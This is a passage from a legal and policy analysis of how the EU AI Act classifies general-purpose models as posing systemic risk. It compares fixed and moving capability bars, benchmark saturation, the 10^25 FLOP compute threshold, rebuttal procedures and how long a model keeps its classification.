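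### What happens when the reference model changes

For example, the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet has benchmark results of 0.775, 0.561, 0.566 and 0.939, which contribute 2.02, 1.83, 1.30 and 1.86 in the formula. Subtracting 5.25 from their sum gives 1.76, or 1.78 with unrounded weights. This is well above GPT-4o's 0.99.

But Hobbhahn and colleagues say that OpenAI's o1 or Claude Sonnet 4 would have been a more realistic reference by July 2025. Their results include neither model, but they do include o1's early preview version, which scored 2.79. The table applies both bars to six of their 33 models.

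| Model | MMLU-Pro | GPQA-diamond | MATH-level-5 | HumanEval | Score | Bar at GPT-4o (0.99) | Bar at o1-preview (2.79) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 0.792 | 0.662 | 0.952 | 0.970 | 3.11 | In | In |
| o1-preview | 0.813 | 0.717 | 0.730 | 0.951 | 2.79 | In | In |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 0.775 | 0.561 | 0.566 | 0.939 | 1.78 | In | Out |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.714 | 0.449 | 0.603 | 0.823 | 1.11 | In | Out |
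| GPT-4o | 0.735 | 0.439 | 0.476 | 0.902 | 0.99 | In | Out |
| Mistral Large (November 2024) | 0.697 | 0.419 | 0.556 | 0.866 | 0.94 | Out | Out |

Nine of the 33 models have high-impact capabilities when GPT-4o is the reference, but only two do when the reference is o1-preview, even though the models themselves have not changed.

The paper accepts this result. It recommends reviewing the benchmarks, the threshold and the testing instructions every six months, and acknowledges that some models "may no longer be considered to have high-impact capabilities" after the threshold rises. Lowering the threshold could in theory bring models back into the category, but the paper considers that counter-intuitive while capabilities keep improving.

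Models leave the class this way only if the regulator applies the new bar to old scores. On the notification-date reading, the regulator would instead keep a dated list of bars. Claude 3.5 Sonnet would stay in the class because it cleared the GPT-4o bar, and the o1 bar would apply only to later models.

The proposal is also slightly circular. It would set the threshold between the least capable model in the "most advanced" group and the most capable model outside it, so someone must know which models are in the group before setting the threshold meant to identify them. A visible gap in the scores would help, but there isn't one near GPT-4o. Mistral Large scores only 0.05 lower and would have closed that difference with 1.6 more percentage points on GPQA-diamond.

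In the paper's robustness test, random errors of typically 2.5 percentage points in the benchmark results barely changed the order of the models (a rank correlation of 0.97, where 1 means no change). Classification is less reliable for models near the bar. Independent errors of that size in all four results shift the total by about 0.13, more than twice the gap between Mistral Large and GPT-4o. With the bar held at 0.99, Mistral Large would clear it roughly one time in three. Real measurement errors are probably smaller, since the paper calls these perturbations big, but a regulator would still need a rule for borderline models.

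Adding up results also lets strength in one field make up for weakness in another. Qwen2.5-72B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, scores below GPT-4o on MMLU-Pro and HumanEval and barely above it on GPQA-diamond. It meets the threshold mainly because it is much better at mathematics. Allowing such offsets seems a reasonable way to read "match or exceed", but not the only one. The single score captures only 69% of the variation between models in the paper's data.

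Mistakes in running the tests can matter far more than any of this. DeepSeek-R1, one of the strongest models of early 2025, scored −2.66, well below the smallest Llama 3 model, because it kept running out of space before it gave an answer. Hobbhahn and colleagues point out this fault and describe the exercise as a proof of concept. But a provider that wants to stay out of the class has a reason to make such mistakes on purpose. Hobbhahn and colleagues would therefore prescribe how to run each test, forbid training on the test questions, and use the regulator's result if it is substantially better than the provider's under the same method. They also expect concern for reputation to discourage deliberately low scores, since companies advertise their models with the same benchmarks. This probably works for a company's best model, but less well for an older model it no longer advertises.

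### When benchmarks stop separating models

The formula's maximum score is 4.90, for a model with perfect results on all four benchmarks, and the leading models were already close to that in 2025. GPT-5, released in August that year, scored 87% on MMLU-Pro and 85% on GPQA-diamond in Epoch AI's table. If we guess that it scored 98% on each of the other two, its total would be about 3.99. That leaves 0.91 for all the progress since then, not much more than the 0.79 gap between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A regulator who kept raising the threshold on this scale would soon reach the maximum.

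*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel et al., 2026) studies this problem, known as saturation, across 60 language model benchmarks. It calls a benchmark saturated when the top models' results are too close to separate reliably and also near the highest level that anyone has reached or seems likely to reach. If only the first condition holds, it calls this stagnation, because a new kind of model might still pull ahead.

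Their saturation index compares the gap between the first- and fifth-ranked models with the expected error in that gap. If *R* is the gap divided by the expected error, the index is exp(−*R*²). It is 1 when the five models tie and approaches 0 as the gap grows. They count a value of 0.7 or more as high saturation and 0.9 or more as very high.

On MMLU-Pro, for example, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4 all scored 87% in Epoch AI's 2025 table, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 86% and o3 scored 85%. Assuming a round 10,000 questions, this two-point gap gives an index of about 0.85. Yet the Joint Research Centre proposal would not count MMLU-Pro as saturated, because it requires the three best models to be within one percentage point of the benchmark's natural ceiling, which is normally 100%. The regulator may lower the ceiling if some of the answer keys are wrong, but otherwise the rule would keep a benchmark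 that can no longer rank the leading models.

Akhtar and colleagues found saturation in nearly half of the 60 benchmarks they studied. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of problems in model evaluation, reports that 29 had high or very high saturation, including 14 with very high saturation. Saturation was only somewhat more common in older benchmarks, at 54.5% for those more than five years old and 42.9% for those under two.

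However, the exact count depends on how the expected error is calculated. Akhtar and colleagues calculate it as if a test had only the square root of its real number of questions, so that huge tests don't look artificially precise. When they used the full number instead, the order of the benchmarks stayed much the same, but only 18% remained in the same saturation category. For the MMLU-Pro example, the index would fall from 0.85 to almost zero. Whether a regulator considers five models tied can therefore depend on an assumption about errors that few providers would think to check.

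New benchmarks postpone the problem, perhaps only briefly. Models gained 30 percentage points in one year on Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark designed to be hard for AI, and Stanford HAI concluded that tests meant to last for years were becoming saturated within months. At that pace, the six-monthly review that Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest seems about right for a moving bar, or even a little too infrequent.

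### Keeping an old bar in place

The static reading is easier to apply when benchmarks saturate, because its bar is fixed in 2024. If GPT-4o scored 44% on a test and every new model scores above 90%, the test is useless for ranking the new models but still shows that they all outperform GPT-4o.

The regulator will eventually have to replace the benchmarks. Questions from old public benchmarks can leak into training data, so a high score may reflect memory instead of ability. Companies also stop reporting results on tests that no longer make their models look good. Once the benchmarks change, GPT-4o's score of 0.99 won't be comparable with scores on the new tests, because the weights and the constant in the formula came from the old tests and the 33 models tested on them. Someone will have to work out which score on the new tests represents the same capability.

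The obvious way is to run the old reference model on the new tests, but this only works if the model is still available. An open model is therefore a safer reference, since anyone who has downloaded the weights can keep running it. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B would be a reasonable stand-in for GPT-4o, because the two score almost the same on Epoch AI's index (129.05 and 129.27).

A test hard enough for current models may be too hard for a 2024 model. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) uses an index of difficult current benchmarks and warns that 2023 models score so low on it that their order is unreliable. The same will happen to 2024 models as the tests get harder. A regulator can get around this by linking each test to a slightly newer one through models scored on both. Epoch's index shows that a common scale from 2023 to 2026 is possible, though the links add uncertainty.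 Its range for the August 2024 version of GPT-4o is 126.95 to 133.46. A threshold set at that model would therefore have a 6.5-point range of uncertainty, which is most of the roughly 8-point gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

### How many models pass a 2024 bar

On Epoch's index, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the strongest of these mid-2024 models, with a score of 130.00 in its original June version. Suppose the static bar is there, which is about as high as a bar for August 2024 could reasonably be. Nearly all the models from 2025 and 2026 that Epoch has scored are above it, including many that their makers sell as small and cheap:

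| Model | Release | Score on Epoch's index | Points above the June 2024 bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | March 2025 | 131.14 | 1.14 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | April 2025 | 130.92 | 0.92 |
| GPT-5 nano | August 2025 | 140.95 | 10.95 |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | February 2026 | 144.88 | 14.88 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | March 2026 | 146.23 | 16.23 |

The first two plausibly match the bar but are too close to it for anyone to be sure that they exceed it. The last three exceed it by a wide margin. GPT-5.4 nano, the smallest model in its family, almost matches the June 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was one of the best models in the world nine months earlier. Qwen 3.5 Flash even surpasses o1, so it would still have been covered if the bar had moved once, in mid-2025, to the level Hobbhahn and colleagues then thought realistic.

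Some of these models are small enough to run at home. Using data from 2025, Epoch AI estimated that one gaming graphics card costing under $2,500 could run models equal to the best available 6 to 12 months before. An 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 from May 2025 equalled the original GPT-4o, then a year old, on MMLU-Pro, at 74%, and beat it on GPQA-diamond by 61% to 49%. A capability threshold fixed in 2024 would include such models, whether or not their risks justify the duties in Article 55.

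These figures probably overstate the capabilities of small and open models somewhat. Epoch notes that developers of small open models are more likely to tune them for particular benchmarks, and that open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones. A regulator using private test questions would find fewer models above the 2024 bar, although a model with a 15-point lead on the index could have a substantially inflated score and still clear it.

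A moving threshold also has to account for how quickly other models catch up. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by four months since January, slightly longer than the previous estimate of three. The lag is six months if the open model must score higher than the closed one, rather than just be statistically hard to distinguish from it. yaroslavvb's figures from the same month show a similar lag for one pair, with the open model GLM-5.2 matching GPT-5.4 after 3.4 months.

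Suppose the Commission set the bar at the level of the best model on 1 January and left it there until 1 July. With a four-month lag, the leading open models would reach it around the start of May and count as "most advanced" for two months, even though better closed models had appeared in the meantime. With a six-month lag, they would reach it around 1 July, just as the Commission raised it above their level.

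## The training-compute threshold under each reading

The compute presumption in Article 51(2) lets the European Commission classify a model before it can be benchmarked, sometimes before training starts, because a company knows how much computing it has planned long before it knows what the model will be able to do. The presumption is compatible with both the static and the dynamic reading, but each calls for a different threshold. The legislators agreed on a threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations in December 2023, and it has not changed since.

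### From estimate to decision

A provider starts by estimating the compute. For language models, the usual approximation is

Training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

where a token is a word or part of one. Meta trained Llama 3.1-405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. That gives 3.8 × 10^25 operations, the same figure as in Epoch AI's list of large models. A provider can also work from its hardware. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, calculate that one NVIDIA A100 chip at full speed performs 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week. Reaching 10^25 in a week would therefore take about 53,000 of these chips, and more in practice, since chips rarely run at full speed.

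Deciding what to count in the total is harder. *Recital 111* of the Act covers work meant to improve a model before release, including pre-training (the long initial run on a large body of data), generating synthetic training data, and fine-tuning. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, partly because fine-tuning usually adds about 1%. That figure dates from 2024 and is probably too low for reasoning models, which developers train further with a lot of reinforcement learning. *Stellungnahme Gutachten SG2506230035*, a submission in the German parliament's lobby register, objects that developers cannot isolate the compute used to generate the synthetic part of a dataset.

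If the estimate is above 10^25, the provider has two weeks to notify the European Commission. In its 2025 guidelines, the Commission asks for the estimate to two significant digits, such as 2.3 × 10^25, and an explanation of how the provider arrived at it. A provider with a lower estimate must keep tracking total compute during and after training, in case later work takes the model over the threshold.

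The Commission relies heavily on the companies' own figures. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that three civil society groups have urged the EU in an open letter to build the capacity to verify such claims, including those about compute. The firms that supply the computing power can confirm how much a developer used, but only if someone asks them. Heim and Koessler count this external verification among the advantages of compute as a measure.

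The provider may attach a rebuttal to its notification. It can argue that the model will not have high-impact capabilities, citing benchmark forecasts and facts such as the number of parameters, the training data and the tools the model will use. It can also accept that the model will have these capabilities but argue that, for some other reason, the model presents no systemic risk. The Commission does not accept existing or planned safety measures as such a reason, because it considers them part of managing a risk that remains.

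The provider carries the burden of proof, and its arguments must be "sufficiently substantiated" and "manifestly" call the presumption into question. The word "manifestly" isn't in Article 52(2), which requires the provider to "demonstrate" that its model, exceptionally, presents no systemic risk. The Commission seems to have taken it from the Digital Markets Act, the EU law on dominant online platforms, which uses almost the same wording for companies that exceed certain size thresholds and contest their status. It probably means a plausible doubt is not enough, but the provider doesn't have to prove its case completely. A rebuttal should fail if the provider forecasts a score of 84 against a bar of 85, with a few points of error either way, but should succeed for model B in the earlier example, which has 70 points against the same bar.

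The Commission also considers how far the model's compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. If two providers have identical benchmark forecasts, the one whose model used 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP has a better case than the one whose model used 9 × 10^25 FLOP.

Before rejecting a rebuttal, the Commission sends the provider a draft decision, hears its response and gives it access to the file. The guidelines set no deadline for this process, but a provider must still meet its systemic-risk duties while a rebuttal is pending, so it can't delay them by filing a weak one.

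### Does a moving bar make the threshold pointless?

In their 2025 draft, Hacker and colleagues use the threshold to argue for a fixed bar. Suppose that model B took 2 × 10^25 operations to train, so it is presumed to belong to the class. If the bar has moved to 85, its provider can rebut the presumption by pointing to benchmarks on which B trails the leading models. Every case then depends on the vague comparison with the "most advanced" models rather than on the much clearer compute threshold. Hacker and colleagues conclude that a dynamic reading would make the threshold "quite obsolete". With a bar fixed in 2024, the conflict hardly arises, because nearly any competently trained model above 10^25 operations would match the best models of that year.

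Providers probably could not refute the presumption immediately, though. Early notifications rest on forecasts, and the legislators accept in recital 111 that a model's full capabilities may become clearer only after its release. With so little evidence, the outcome depends on who bears the burden of proof. Without the presumption, the Commission would have to show that a model that has not been trained yet will match the best in the world. The presumption also settles every case in which the provider files no rebuttal, and a company that plans to advertise its next model as one of the best may be reluctant to argue the opposite to a regulator.

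Heim and Koessler describe compute thresholds as an "initial filter" that selects models for closer examination and should not by itself determine what their developers have to do. Such a filter is still useful when a later test reverses its result, because even if the provider successfully rebuts the classification, the Commission has a file on a model it might otherwise know little about.

However, the burden of proof matters most in close cases, which become rarer as the frontier moves further above the threshold. The largest training run known to Epoch AI is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 operations. A model trained with 1.2 × 10^25 operations uses about 2% of that, and its provider would often have an easy rebuttal. If most models above the threshold were in this position, the Commission would routinely accept rebuttals that Article 52(2) treats as exceptional. Hacker and colleagues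 are right about that situation.

Article 51(3) addresses this problem by requiring the Commission to update the threshold when necessary. If the Commission raised the threshold to 10^26, model B would no longer trigger the presumption, and most models that still did would be close enough to the frontier for the burden of proof to matter. A moving bar makes an outdated threshold nearly pointless, which is a good reason to update the threshold but weak grounds for concluding that the bar cannot move, since the legislators anticipated the problem and gave the Commission the power to deal with it.

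### Capable models below the threshold

On the static reading, the threshold instead misses some models that belong in the class. Qwen2.5-72B took 7.9 × 10^24 operations to train, according to Epoch AI, so the presumption doesn't apply to it. But on Hobbhahn and colleagues' formula, it scores slightly higher than GPT-4o, which Epoch estimates took nearly five times as much compute. If the bar is fixed at GPT-4o, Qwen2.5-72B has high-impact capabilities under Article 51(1)(a) and belongs in the class regardless of its training compute.

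Under the European Commission's guidelines, a provider must notify the Commission only if its model crosses the 10^25 FLOP training-compute threshold, or if it modifies a model that already has high-impact capabilities extensively enough to cross a separate threshold. The Commission explains in two footnotes that these are the only triggers until a delegated act adds other criteria.

The footnotes in the Commission's guidelines are hard to reconcile with Article 52(1), which requires notification when a model meets the capability condition in Article 51(1)(a). Elsewhere in the guidelines, the Commission states that a provider breaches Article 52(1) if it fails to notify such a model. A provider that follows the footnotes could therefore have all the duties in Article 55 without having to notify the Commission. The Commission is unlikely to fine a company for relying on its guidelines, but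 a court could still apply Article 52(1) as written.

The Commission can still designate such a model, with help from the scientific panel. The panel has 60 experts, whose work includes model classification, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). They have many models to monitor. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) estimated that 324 or more models were likely to exceed 10^23 FLOP, about ten times the number then known to exceed 10^25. Most of the models between those two thresholds were probably well short of the 2024 frontier.

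The dynamic reading doesn't avoid this problem entirely. Epoch AI judges from the small size of OpenAI's o3-mini that its training probably took less than 10^25 operations. Yet in Hobbhahn and colleagues' results, it cleared even the higher bar, set at o1-preview. Developers often produce small, capable models by distillation, which trains them on the outputs of a large model. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (2025) lists distillation, efficiency gains and reinforcement learning as developments that undermine the compute threshold. Recital 111 counts the compute used to generate synthetic data, so part of the large model's compute may belong in the small model's total. Outsiders can rarely tell how much.

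If the bar moves, the problem is limited to small models that match the current leading models, but if it stays at the 2024 level, the problem grows every year because developers need less and less compute to reach it. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the compute needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months.

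The 28 months from August 2024 to December 2026 allow three and a half halvings, which would reduce the compute needed to match GPT-4o from 3.8 × 10^25 operations to about 3.4 × 10^24. Even if each halving took 14 months, the requirement would fall to 9.5 × 10^24, just below the threshold. The estimate is based on how well models up to 2023 predicted text, so it may not translate exactly into benchmark scores. But to match the compute threshold to a capability bar fixed in 2024, a regulator would probably now have to lower the threshold, perhaps to a third of its present level.

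### How many models exceed 10^25

Under the dynamic reading, a regulator would have to raise the threshold. At the end of 2023, just after the political agreement on the Act, only four models in Epoch AI's data exceeded 10^25 FLOP, and the largest, Google's Gemini Ultra, used 5 × 10^25. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% range of four to six. Grok 4, released in July 2025, used 50 times the threshold. If fivefold growth continued from there, the largest training run would reach about 5 × 10^27 FLOP by December 2026. However, Epoch's summary page, which links to data from July 2026, still lists Grok 4 as the largest known run. Either growth has slowed or developers no longer publish enough for Epoch to make an estimate.

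*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts how many models will exceed various thresholds. Kumar and Manning first project the total compute available for AI, which grows by a median factor of 4.1 a year. They assign 40% of it to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% after that. They divide this compute among models of different sizes in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023, and repeat the simulation 1,000 times. The table gives their median forecasts, with 90% ranges in brackets for the fixed thresholds.

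| Year | Total above 10^25 at year's end | Total above 10^26 at year's end | New models that year within a factor of ten of the largest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 14 |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 15 |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 16 |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 15 |

The actual counts fit the forecast so far, but they end too early to test it for 2026. Epoch AI lists 33 models above 10^25 and mentions another 22 that might be, with the newest entries from mid-2025. Kumar and Manning's medians are 23 for the end of 2024 and 45 for the end of 2025, and the midpoint is 34. They show that their method reproduces the counts for 2020 to 2023, but this is weak evidence because they fitted it to data from those years.

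For 2026, Kumar and Manning's projections can be compared mainly with other forecasts. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, wrote in April that tens of models would probably pass 10^25 in the coming months, which is consistent with Kumar and Manning's median increase of 32 over the year. Epoch AI forecasts about 30 models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, slightly more than Kumar and Manning's 24, with 10 in its conservative scenario and 80 in its aggressive one. Based on these figures, the number of models above 10^25 in December 2026 will probably be between 50 and 120.

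The Commission won't receive that many notifications, because the totals include retired models, models that never reached the EU market, and video generators such as OpenAI's Sora, which may not count as general-purpose models. But both forecasts use Epoch AI's database of notable models, so they leave out some obscure or unannounced models.

### Tying the threshold to the largest run

Kumar and Manning also consider a threshold that moves with the frontier. A regulator could, for example, reset it every three months to a tenth of the largest training run so far. This would bring in a steady 14 to 16 new models a year. The fixed threshold of 10^25 brings in about 32 in 2026 and 48 in 2028, going by the differences between the yearly medians. A regulator with a fixed number of staff would prefer the steady flow.

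A relative threshold fits the dynamic reading, and it can compare a model either with other models at the time of its release or with the largest run to date. Epoch AI's database does the first. It calls a model "frontier" if it was among the top five by training compute when it was released, so the model keeps the label afterwards. The notification-date reading works in much the same way. If the Commission instead compared old models with the largest run to date, they would soon lose the classification. If the compute of the largest run grew fivefold a year, even a model that set the record at its release would fall below a tenth of the largest run after about 17 months.

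One company's training run can also distort a relative threshold. In February 2025, xAI released Grok-3, which Epoch AI estimates took 4.6 × 10^26 operations to train. A threshold set at a tenth of the largest run would then have been 4.6 × 10^25. That would probably have excluded Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the leading models at the time, which came out the same month. Epoch's central estimate for it is 3.4 × 10^25, though the true figure could be between 1.1 × 10^25 and 10^26.

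The Commission could get a similar result by raising a fixed threshold in steps. Kumar and Manning forecast 24 models above 10^26 at the end of 2026, almost the same as the 23 above 10^25 two years earlier. The same pattern holds for 2027 and 2028. The Commission would therefore need to raise the threshold tenfold about every two years to keep the total steady. Raising the number in steps would also avoid the question of whether a delegated act may replace it with a formula, which Article 51(3) does not clearly settle.

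### Why the threshold is still 10^25

Requests to change the threshold began before the rules applied. The French government wanted the Commission to update the threshold and the criteria by 2 August 2025 (Bertuzzi and Comte, 2025, *EU threshold for AI models with 'systemic risk' needs reviewing, France urges*). The submission in the German lobby register called 10^25 too blunt and asked for an increase. MLex's *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*, probably from the summer of 2025, reported that the Commission would brief governments that September on its plans for an update. But in April 2026, Bertuzzi wrote that the Commission had still not committed to an update, although experts and governments had urged it to.

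The European Commission's text of Article 51 as of 27 July 2026 still sets the threshold at 10^25, so no delegated act had changed it by then. Nothing public suggests that the Commission proposed or adopted such an act between then and early December.

There are good arguments for both raising and lowering the threshold. Heim and Koessler cite better training methods as a reason to lower it. Their reasons to raise it include evidence that the models it covers pose little risk, and the growing number of smaller companies that would otherwise have to comply. The Commission's rejection of a fixed capability level also supports raising it.

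Raising the threshold would also leave more capable models below it, where nothing currently triggers notification. At 10^26, the presumption would no longer cover GPT-4.5 or Claude Sonnet 4, which Epoch AI estimates at 6.4 × 10^25 and 5 × 10^25. The Commission could limit this effect by adding a benchmark score as a second trigger in the same delegated act, since Article 51(3) also allows it to supplement the benchmarks and indicators. It would then have to decide which benchmarks to use and what score to require.

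Even if the Commission adopted a delegated act in December 2026, the Parliament and the Council would normally have three months to object under Article 97, and either could extend that period by another three. The threshold will therefore probably remain at 10^25 until at least the spring of 2027.

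## When a model gains, keeps or loses the classification

A model whose training compute exceeds 10^25 operations enters the systemic-risk class without any decision by the European Commission. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a model enters the class as soon as it meets either condition in Article 51(1), and the extra duties apply to its provider from then on. Leaving the class is harder and requires either an accepted rebuttal or a successful reassessment. Neither route suits a model whose only change is its age.

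### The moment of entry

A model gains systemic-risk status under the compute threshold when its training total passes 10^25 floating-point operations, which may be months after the provider notified the Commission of its plans. Notifying late doesn't postpone the status. If the provider never notifies the Commission, the Commission can designate the model when it finds out, but the provider's duties still run from the day the model crossed the threshold. The provider may then face a fine for failing to notify, and has probably neglected its other duties in the meantime.

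When the Commission designates a model under Annex XIII, by contrast, the duties begin only once it informs the provider. The difference makes sense, since a provider can add up its own compute but can't predict the outcome of the Commission's assessment.

Under Article 51(1)(a), a model should also qualify on its capabilities alone, however little compute it used. But in its general FAQ on the Act, the European Commission says it does not expect providers of models below 10^25 operations to notify them, or to carry out the safety and security duties, unless it has designated those models. This goes further than the footnotes in the guidelines, which limited only the duty to notify. Designations aside, the comparison with "the most advanced" models therefore hardly ever brings a model into the class. Its main use is to exclude models, when a provider above the threshold argues that its model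 does not match them.

### What an accepted rebuttal does

If the Commission accepts a rebuttal, the model loses its systemic-risk classification when the provider learns of the decision. According to the European Commission's guidelines, the provider must notify the Commission again if the facts behind the decision change substantially, or if it learns that the decision rested on substantially incomplete, incorrect or misleading information. The Commission may then reverse its decision. It may also designate the model under Annex XIII later, regardless of how it ruled on the rebuttal.

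Suppose the Commission accepts a rebuttal for Model B in December 2026 because B scores 70 against a bar of 85. If the provider trains B further and raises its score to 88 the following spring, the facts have changed substantially and the provider must notify again. If rivals instead raise the bar to 92, the change favours B and nobody has a reason to reopen the case.

Under the guidelines, a provider whose rebuttal was accepted must report changed facts, but a provider whose rebuttal failed has no matching right to have changed facts considered. It has no such right even if, for example, its model scored 84 against a bar of 85 at the time and is far behind a year later.

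The European Commission's FAQ softens this a little. The Commission may consider information that arrives after the notification, and its decision, whether it accepts or rejects the arguments, may allow for uncertainty and "outline conditions for potential future reassessment". For instance, the Commission could reject a rebuttal based on forecasts but offer to reassess the model once it is finished and has test results. In principle, the conditions could include a rise in the standard for classification, though the FAQ doesn't mention that.

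This does not help a provider that filed no rebuttal, because there is no decision to attach conditions to. Article 52(2) lets a provider present its arguments "with its notification", and no article provides for submitting new ones later.

### Designation and reassessment

The Commission designates a model by weighing the criteria in Annex XIII together. The recital in Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V*, a law firm's copy of the chapter on models, provides for an "overall assessment", so no single criterion has to be decisive. One criterion is the model's reach, which the Commission presumes to be sufficient once the provider has made the model available to at least 10,000 registered businesses in the EU, as Hacker and colleagues explain. The Commission assesses the number of end users separately.

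The presumption covers only reach. The Commission still has to find that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models with high-impact capabilities, though a wide reach is good evidence of impact. The presumption also depends on how many businesses can get the model, not how much they use it, so a model might still be above 10,000 after most of its customers have switched to a newer one.

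The provider of a designated model can ask for a reassessment under Article 52(5), at the earliest six months after the designation. In the European Commission's current text of the article, the request must contain "objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since the designation. The Commission must take the request into account, but it can decline to reassess. If it reassesses and keeps the designation, the provider must wait at least six months from that decision before asking again.

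A rival's release could be one of these new reasons. It is objective and would have happened since the designation. It also bears on the legal test, because if the bar moves as new models come out, a model can lose the required equivalence even though it hasn't changed.

However, Article 52(5) ties the reassessment to Annex XIII, whose criteria mostly describe the model itself: its size, training data and compute, inputs and outputs, autonomy, tools and users. None of these changes immediately when a rival releases a better model, though some may change later as customers leave.

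The answer should therefore depend on the grounds for the designation. If the Commission relied on benchmark results close to those of the leading models, a provider could fairly point out that the leaders have since moved far ahead. If it relied on the model's 12,000 business customers, a rival's launch doesn't matter until those customers have left. Even in the first case, a single release would rarely be enough, because one new model seldom advances the state of the art very far. A provider would do better to wait a year or two and present the whole change at once.

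### No exit for models that entered through compute

The reassessment procedure covers only models that the Commission designated "pursuant to paragraph 4" of Article 52, which means under Annex XIII. It excludes models that qualified because of their compute, which probably make up nearly all of the class, and models that the Commission designated because their providers had failed to notify it. The recital is broader and refers to any provider "whose model has been designated", but it still excludes models that the Commission never designated.

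A provider in this position has few options. It can stop offering the model, but the guidelines count a model's use as part of its lifecycle, and no company can recall weights that others have downloaded. It can also hope that the Commission raises the compute threshold. Under Article 51(2), a model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities when its training compute "is greater" than the threshold, so a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations would no longer trigger the presumption if the threshold rose to 10^26. The Act doesn't specify whether such a change would apply to models already classified. The Commission could settle this in the delegated act, which would be the simplest way to remove many older models from the class at once.

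The missing procedure affects the four positions on the capability bar differently. If the bar is fixed in August 2024, the gap causes no problem, because Model A's 60 will always exceed a bar of 58. Supporters of a nearly fixed bar would presumably welcome the gap, since it keeps Model A in the class even if the bar rises slightly. On the notification-date reading, a model keeps the status for its whole lifecycle.

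Only the reading that requires continual re-measurement has a serious problem. Models enter the class without a decision, so under this reading they would presumably leave it without one too, on the day the threshold rose above them. Each provider would have to work out that day for itself.

Article 52(6) requires the Commission to ensure that a list of systemic-risk models is published, subject to trade secrets, and to keep it "up to date". Removals after accepted rebuttals and successful reassessments are enough to explain this instruction, so it does not require the dynamic reading, even if a list that only ever grew would not need it.

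The list also only records a model's status, so the extra duties apply to a model above the threshold even if it is not listed. If status depended on how a model compared with the most advanced models, the Commission would have to recheck every listed model whenever those improved, and perhaps 50 to 120 models worldwide are already above 10^25 operations. Legislators who wanted these rechecks would probably have set a schedule for them.

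### Later versions of the same model

Tracking a model over time also requires knowing when it stops being the same model. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a model's lifecycle begins with its large pre-training run, and everything the same provider later develops from that run counts as the same model, whether before or after release. This includes versions that are renamed or compressed to run on cheaper hardware.

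The European Commission says in its FAQ that it chose this rule "for now" to provide legal certainty, because it is hard to say which modifications are large enough to create a new model. It admits that people may need non-public details about training to tell whether a release is a new model. AIAL, an Irish research group, had this problem when it checked the training-data summaries that providers must publish, in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*. OpenAI had published a summary for GPT 5.6 Luna but not for GPT 5.6 Sol. One summary may be enough if Sol is built on Luna, but AIAL could not tell whether it is.

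Under a different rule, another company that modifies the model becomes the provider of the modified version if the modification uses more than a third as much compute as the original training. For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, the modification would have to use more than 10^25 operations, so few companies would meet the threshold.

The same-model rule affects the readings differently. Suppose A's provider keeps training it and its score rises from 60 to 88. With continual re-measurement, A might have left the class earlier and would now re-enter it. On the notification-date reading, A never left the class, so its status doesn't change. The rule also keeps weak versions in the class. If A's provider sells a compressed version that scores 45, that version shares A's status, even though it would have failed the test on its own in 2024.

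### A model from 2024

Model A came out in mid-2024. Suppose that training it took 3 × 10^25 operations, that nobody has improved it since, and that the moving bar rose steadily from 58 at the model's release to 68 in January 2026.

| Date | Moving bar | Position of Model A, which scores 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2024 | 58 | A is among the most advanced models, but the Act is not yet in force |
| October 2024 | 60 | The bar draws level with A. Article 51 does not apply yet |
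| 2 August 2025 | About 65 | Article 51 begins to apply, and A's compute triggers the presumption |
| December 2026 | 85 | A's provider still has eight months to comply |
| 2 August 2027 | Above 85 | The transitional period ends |

The last date is 2 August 2027. Article 111(3) gives providers until then to comply with the Act for models placed on the market before 2 August 2025. The July 2026 amendments did not change the timetable for general-purpose models.

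If the bar is fixed at 58, A's provider must have all four Article 55 duties in place by August 2027, three years after the release. On the fully dynamic reading, A had fallen below the bar ten months before the classification rules applied, so only the compute presumption keeps it in the class, and the provider has a strong case for rebutting that presumption.

The notification-date reading was meant to keep A classified as a model with systemic risk, because A met the 2024 standard. But no provider could have notified the Commission in 2024, because Article 52 did not yet apply. Under the guidelines, providers should notify within two weeks of 2 August 2025 only for models due to reach the market after that date. For older models, providers seem to have until August 2027 to notify. A provider that waited until July 2027 could then ask the Commission to compare its model's score of 60 with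 the scores of the best models at that time.

So for models from before August 2025, the middle position may lead to the same result as the fully dynamic one, and providers benefit from waiting. The Commission could prevent this by measuring older models against the bar as it stood on their release date, but the guidelines don't provide for that. Under the guidelines, the status begins when a model meets the condition, which would support a comparison as of 2 August 2025, though A would still be about five points short of the bar on that date.

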